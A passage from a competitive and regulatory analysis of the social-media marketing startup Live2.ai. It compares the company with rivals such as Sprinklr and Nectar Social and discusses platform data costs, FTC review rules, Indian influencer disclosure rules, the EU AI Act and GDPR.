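| Growth on a year earlier | 1% | 11% | 71% |
| Customers | More than 1,600 | 3,926 paying at least $30,000 a year, plus smaller ones | 245 |
| Average yearly subscription | Up to $490,000 | About $76,000 among those 3,926 | $16,700 |

Sprinklr spent $24.4 million on research and development in three months, far more than Live2.ai's whole round, so it could afford to copy any feature that sold well. But its subscription revenue rose only 3% from a year earlier, while the cost of delivering those subscriptions rose 18%. Sprinklr gives no reason for the higher cost, though AI models and purchased data are both plausible causes.

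Sprout is slowing too. FinancialContent's *Sprout Social’s (NASDAQ:SPT) Q3 2026* (2026) reports growth of 8.3% for the third quarter and a forecast of about 3% for the fourth. The stock market valued Sprout at $733 million, or 1.5 times its yearly revenue. If Live2.ai's investors paid eight times ARR, as guessed earlier, the company must keep growing much faster than Sprout to justify that price.

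Sprinklr's customers are adopting AI agents gradually. An executive quoted in CX Today's *Can Sprinklr Customers Keep Up With Its AI-Powered CX Ambitions?* counted more than 200 "AI engagements" in September. If each engagement involved a different customer, about an eighth of Sprinklr's customers would be included, and some of the engagements may be trials.

Brandwatch, a British listening firm, is harder to measure because Cision, a private company that sells public relations software, bought it in 2021. Brandwatch's main strength is an archive that it says holds more than a trillion posts. An analyst can use the archive to check whether complaints about dry lipstick rise every winter, which isn't possible with a system that started collecting posts last month.

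### Bazaarvoice and customer reviews

Bazaarvoice collects reviews for brands and passes them on to retailers. If a shopper reviews a lipstick on the brand's website, her review can also appear on a large chain's page for the same lipstick. Bazaarvoice also sends people free samples in return for reviews. In 2020 it bought Curalate, whose shoppable galleries of Instagram posts resemble Live2.ai's social wall.

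Bazaarvoice is private and publishes no quarterly results, but it has claimed more than 10,000 brands and retailers as clients. Live2.ai would find the network of retailers much harder to copy than the galleries, because brands join to reach the retailers and retailers join to get the brands' reviews. Live2.ai has an advantage in spotting trends, because many people post about a product without having bought it or been asked for a review.

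### Nectar Social, from launch to Series A

Nectar Social, in Palo Alto, California, is the closest match to Live2.ai. Sisters Misbah and Farah Uraizee, who had worked at Meta in product and engineering, started it in 2023. In *Nectar Social buzzes out of stealth with $10.6 million backing* (Garfinkle, 2025), Farah said they had seen private messages to brands multiply while brands had poor tools for handling them. They concluded from GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the first version of ChatGPT, that software could now answer those messages convincingly.

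Nectar worked quietly until June 2025, when it announced $10.6 million of pre-seed and seed funding led by GV, Google's venture arm, and True Ventures. Its product answered comments and direct messages, monitored conversations, and linked them to later purchases. Early customers included the soda brand Olipop and the make-up brands Jones Road Beauty and Tower28. Nectar said it had handled more than 500,000 messages, comments and mentions and cut customers' average response time to about five minutes.

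In May 2026 Nectar raised a $30 million Series A, its latest announced round. Menlo Ventures led through its Anthology Fund, which it runs with the AI company Anthropic. GV and True Ventures invested again, joined by Kinship Ventures, the actress Gwyneth Paltrow's firm. The round brought Nectar's total funding to $40.6 million. Nectar planned to spend the money on engineers, platform partnerships and more kinds of work for its agent, which it launched the same day.

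Nectar Social claimed more than 10 million conversations a week, five times as many as three months before. If it had grown steadily at that pace, its conversations would total about 80 million, which is consistent with its other claim, that it has engaged more than 50 million consumers. It is less clear what counts as a conversation, or how many the agent handled without help.

Nectar also attributed $100 million of its customers' revenue to social media, or about $2 for each consumer engaged. Many of the consumers who bought were probably close to buying already, as were the video viewers in Live2.ai's figures. The cosmetics company e.l.f. Beauty reported that Nectar raised its response rate by 60%, but that rate measures the brand's replies, not its sales.

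Live2.ai and Nectar also make nearly the same pitch. Live2.ai's chief executive described brands as drowning in signals five months after Nectar's Farah Uraizee said that "marketers are drowning or arriving too late". Both companies call their product an operating system and sell to beauty brands. Nectar has the better-known investors and received about three times as much new money in its last round, if 70% of Live2.ai's round was primary. Nectar hasn't published its revenue, so it is unclear which business is bigger.

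### Netcore.ai and agents that come with people

Netcore Cloud, a Mumbai company, renamed itself Netcore.ai in July 2026 and rebuilt its product around seven AI agents. *Netcore.ai rebrand puts AI agents at marketing core* (Mitchell, 2026) says the agents plan, run and analyse marketing campaigns across several channels. Netcore has more than 6,500 customer brands, including Unilever, which Xelpmoc also named as a customer of Live2.ai.

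The products overlap less than one might expect from their numbers of agents. Netcore works mainly with a brand's existing customers, using data on what they have bought and agreed to receive. Live2.ai starts with public posts, many by people the brand has never dealt with, so a company like Unilever could have good reason to buy both.

Netcore's more unusual offer is a "growth engineer" for each client, who watches the results and steps in when the agents need human judgement. Netcore says it shares responsibility for those results. Mitchell's report doesn't describe any refund or penalty for missed targets, so the promise may only mean extra attention. Keeping it would also be expensive, because even if one engineer could look after ten clients, Netcore would need 650 engineers to cover every brand it serves.

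Queen One, an American startup whose founders previously built the marketing company Wunderkind, promises even more. AlleyWatch's *Queen One Raises $25M as Brands Demand More Revenue and Lower Costs* (2026) reports that it guarantees at least 50% more revenue at 50% to 75% lower cost. A brand would need to know the baseline for the revenue increase before relying on the guarantee, because revenue can rise for many reasons unrelated to software.

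### One platform or several tools

The case for a single platform is that social media tasks are connected. GV, an investor in Nectar, argues in *Turning Social Engagement into Sales* that brands still manage social media with screenshots and spreadsheets, and that one system can monitor conversations, reply and record the resulting purchases. For example, whoever answers a customer's question about a new lipstick on Thursday should know that she complained on Monday.

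Cost is another argument for consolidation. Stone (2026), in *Sprinklr's Q2 2027 Numbers Signal A Shift In The CX Market*, calls consolidation on one platform "paramount" for lowering costs and simplifying a company's technology. Fewer suppliers mean fewer contracts and security reviews. But Sprinklr has sold such a platform for years, and it should be growing by more than 1% if large companies were rushing to consolidate.

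Specialist tools are easier to test and to replace. A brand that dislikes its review software can change it without losing its crisis alerts, and one supplier's dispute with a social network doesn't stop the brand's other tools from working. A specialist also has to be good at only one thing, while Live2.ai is trying to match listening firms, review companies and influencer agencies at the same time, with perhaps $10 million of new money.

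Investors are still funding specialist companies. Levanta, which connects brands with influencers and manages their sales commissions on Amazon, Walmart and Shopify, raised $22M two months before Live2.ai's smaller round (Cook, 2026, *As the influencer economy drives retail sales, Seattle startup raises $22M*).

A compromise looks sensible for most brands. A large company could keep Sprinklr for listening and buy only the social wall from Live2.ai, which advertises open connections to other marketing software. But this would leave Live2.ai selling the part of its product it has been trying to move beyond.

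### How the posts reach the software

A social listening company can get posts through a platform's API (its official interface for data requests from other programs), through a licensed reseller, or by scraping (copying web pages automatically). Live2.ai says it monitors Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, Reddit and X but hasn't said which method it uses for each.

Nectar claims official data partnerships with Meta, TikTok, LinkedIn, Reddit and X. LXA's *Nectar Social raises $30M to build an agentic OS for marketing* (2026) points out that such access is hard to negotiate and helps make an agent usable for large brands. YouTube isn't on Nectar's list, so even a well-funded company may have gaps in its data access.

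The official interfaces don't give software enough access to monitor "every conversation". In 2025, Meta let an Instagram account search for only 30 different hashtags in any seven days, and the results didn't name the people who posted. Software could count posts about teacup lips, the invented trend from earlier, but couldn't link them to creators from that search alone. TikTok offered its research interface only to academics and other non-commercial researchers, so companies had to use its business tools or make a separate deal.

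YouTube's API was free, with a standard allowance of 10,000 units a day. Each search used 100 units, so the allowance covered 100 searches a day, or less than one search per brand every two days for Live2.ai's 245 brands. Companies could apply for more. Reddit requires a contract for commercial use. In 2023 it set a price of $0.24 per 1,000 requests, each of which can return many posts, but it now negotiates large deals privately.

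Scraping avoids these limits but brings legal risk. In 2022 a US judge found that the analytics firm hiQ broke its contract with LinkedIn by scraping the site, but in 2024 the same judge found that Meta's terms didn't stop the data company Bright Data from collecting public posts while logged out. In October 2025 Reddit sued the search company Perplexity and several data suppliers, accusing them of taking its posts from Google's results pages. A brand could lose its monitoring because of a lawsuit against a supplier it doesn't know about.

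VerticalScope runs more than 1,200 forums for enthusiasts and is building shopping recommendations from their two billion posts, according to PYMNTS's *VerticalScope Turns 2 Billion Forum Posts Into AI Shopping Revenue* (2026). Because it owns the conversations, no other platform can charge it more for that data. But the forums cover particular hobbies, and a cosmetics brand wouldn't learn much about Instagram from them.

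### What X charges

X publishes the clearest prices. It charges pay-as-you-go developers half a cent for each new post it delivers and caps them at 3 million post reads a month. Posting costs 1.5 cents, or 20 cents if the text contains a link, according to a July check in OpenTweet's *X API Pay-Per-Use*. Xpoz (2026), which sells an alternative to X's interface, found the same prices in October.

The table applies them to one brand, the busy one in Live2.ai's own illustration. That brand has 18,200 mentions an hour, about an eighth of them from X.

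| One month on X | Cost | Compared with Live2.ai's average monthly fee ($1,400) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading 20,000 posts | $100 | 7% |
| Reading 1.6 million posts (the busy brand) | $8,200 | Almost six times as much |
| Sending 500 replies a day without links | $225 | 16% |
| Sending 500 replies a day with links | $3,000 | More than twice as much |

An ordinary brand can afford to read posts on X. The price of posting links is more of a problem for Live2.ai, which aims to turn conversations into sales. An agent can recommend a lipstick to a customer at little cost, but a reply that links to the shop costs 13 times as much.

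Live2.ai probably can't use these prices. Duong (2026) explains in *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model* that X intends them for hobbyists, prototypes and applications with few users, and that commercial uses still need an Enterprise plan. Zernio's *X (Twitter) API Pricing Explained* reports that the top tier starts at $42,000 a month. Zernio works in the same market and may benefit from making X look expensive, but if the figure is right, the plan would cost $504,000 a year, or 12% of Live2.ai's June ARR. The same plan would cost Sprinklr less than 0.1% of its revenue.

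X has also tried to deter scraping. Since November 2024, its terms have required anyone who collects more than a million posts in a day without permission to pay $15,000 per million, three times the official price of reading them.

### What a change of terms would do

If X doubled its $42,000 monthly price, Live2.ai would pay another $504,000 a year, or about $2,060 per brand. It could raise its fees by 12%, drop X for smaller customers, or absorb the cost and perhaps stop being EBITDA positive. A reseller's customers face the same problem with less warning because they have no contract with the platform.

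Losing a platform altogether would distort the measurements as well as reduce the number of mentions. The brand with 1,740 of 5,000 mentions has a 34.8% share of voice. If X supplied 1,000 of the 5,000, and 600 of those were about this brand, losing X would leave the brand with 1,140 of 4,000, or 28.5%. A manager could easily mistake that drop for a bad month. The software would also miss a crisis that began on X until people discussed it elsewhere.

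DataSift resold Twitter's posts to other companies until August 2015, when Twitter ended the arrangement and began selling the data itself. DataSift continued with other data sources, and the media-monitoring firm Meltwater bought it in 2018. Sprout Social still warns investors that it may be unable to renew its data agreements on acceptable terms, or at all.

Smaller changes to a platform's terms can matter too. A platform may require software to erase posts that users have deleted, which leaves gaps in an archive, or may forbid using posts to train AI models. X added such a ban in 2025, covering large general-purpose models. Live2.ai would have to check these terms before fine-tuning a model on Hinglish posts, for instance.

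Live2.ai's shoppable videos are much less exposed to the platforms than the newer half of its business. A clip that a brand has permission to use and has uploaded as a file will keep playing in the brand's shop whatever Instagram charges for data.

### Reviews and endorsements in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has banned fake reviews since October 2024. The ban covers reviews and testimonials attributed to people who don't exist, including those written by AI, and paying for reviews on condition that they are positive. The maximum civil penalty, set in 2025, is $53,088 per violation. A court could in theory impose $5.3 million for 100 fake testimonials, which is more than Live2.ai's annual recurring revenue, though actual penalties tend to be much lower.

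The rule mainly limits Live2.ai's social wall and any of its agents that write marketing text. A brand is liable if it publishes a testimonial that it knew or should have known was fake. A software supplier is liable if it creates or sells fake testimonials, but not merely because a customer misuses its display tools.

The rule also forbids a shop from hiding bad reviews while implying that it shows most or all reviews. A wall of selected Instagram posts doesn't obviously break this rule, because nobody submitted the posts to the shop as reviews. But a shop that titled the wall "What all our customers think" would be taking a risk.

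Paid endorsements come under older FTC guides, which the agency revised in 2023. A creator who received money or free products must disclose this where viewers will notice it. If a creator writes "#ad" in the caption of her lipstick video and Live2.ai's wall shows the video without the caption, shoppers won't see the disclosure, so the brand needs to put it back. The brand and the creator can both be liable, and so can intermediaries that help spread an endorsement they know or should know is deceptive. Live2.ai could be one of these intermediaries if its software chose the clip and the company knew about the payment.

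Suppliers that claim to detect fakes face a separate risk. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which had advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate when a test found it was 53% accurate. Live2.ai advertises an "Authenticity & Trust Engine" with a sample screen that reads "Authenticity verified 99.2%". If the company presents that figure as a real result, it will need evidence.

### India's influencer rules

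India's consumer ministry requires influencers to disclose payment, free products, trips and personal ties to a brand in simple words such as "advertisement" or "sponsored", and in the language of the endorsement. The label must stay on screen throughout a live stream, which directly affects Live2.ai's broadcasts, and must appear on every platform that carries the stream. The Campaign Auditor agent could check for missing labels, but it would have to recognise them in Hindi, Tamil and other languages as well as English.

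Brands and influencers can each face a penalty of up to Rs 10 lakh (about $11,000) for a first misleading advertisement and up to Rs 50 lakh for later ones. The regulator can also bar an influencer from endorsing anything for up to a year, or up to three years for a repeat offence. Anyone who is "a party to the publication" can also face the lower penalty, but publishing in the ordinary course of business is a defence. Live2.ai could probably use that defence for a clip that a brand uploaded. The defence would be weaker if an agent selected and published the clip by itself.

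### AI replies to people in Europe

Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has required AI systems that talk directly to people to make clear that they are AI, unless this is obvious. The duty applies to the Autonomous Response agent and the shopping chat, and it falls on the provider, the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name. The provider is normally Live2.ai, even though it is in India and may use another company's language models. A brand that commissioned an agent and ran it under its own name could count as the provider instead.

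An automatic reply from a cosmetics brand's Instagram account isn't obviously AI, since people have always written replies for brands. If the software drafts a reply and an employee approves it, the customer is arguably dealing with the employee rather than the AI. Labelling the replies would be easy and would settle the question, although some customers may like them less.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies. If Live2.ai's turnover is close to its ARR, its maximum fine is about $120,000. A large European customer might worry more about the publicity than the fine.

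### Privacy and public posts

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects personal data even when the person has made it public. A company that collects posts with names attached needs a legal basis, usually a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the effect on the people concerned. It must also consider their objections and tell them about the collection, unless telling them would take disproportionate effort.

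These duties matter most for the graph that links creators to their posts, audiences and campaigns. A lasting profile of a 19-year-old who posts about make-up reveals much more personal information than a count of 60 mentions of teacup lips, especially if the software infers her health or religion, which the law protects more strictly.

The brand is generally the controller, which decides why and how to use the data and has the main responsibility. Live2.ai is then a processor, which acts on the brand's instructions and has narrower duties such as security. But if Live2.ai keeps one graph of creators and sells many brands access to it, it makes those decisions itself and becomes a controller too. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and this maximum is no lower for small companies. The French regulator fined Kaspr, a small firm that collected contact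 details from LinkedIn, €240,000 in 2024.

California and India have looser rules than the EU. California's privacy law doesn't cover most information that people have lawfully made public, and India's data protection act exempts personal data that people have published themselves. Live2.ai could therefore legally build a fuller graph of creators in India than in the EU, and would need to keep the two graphs separate.
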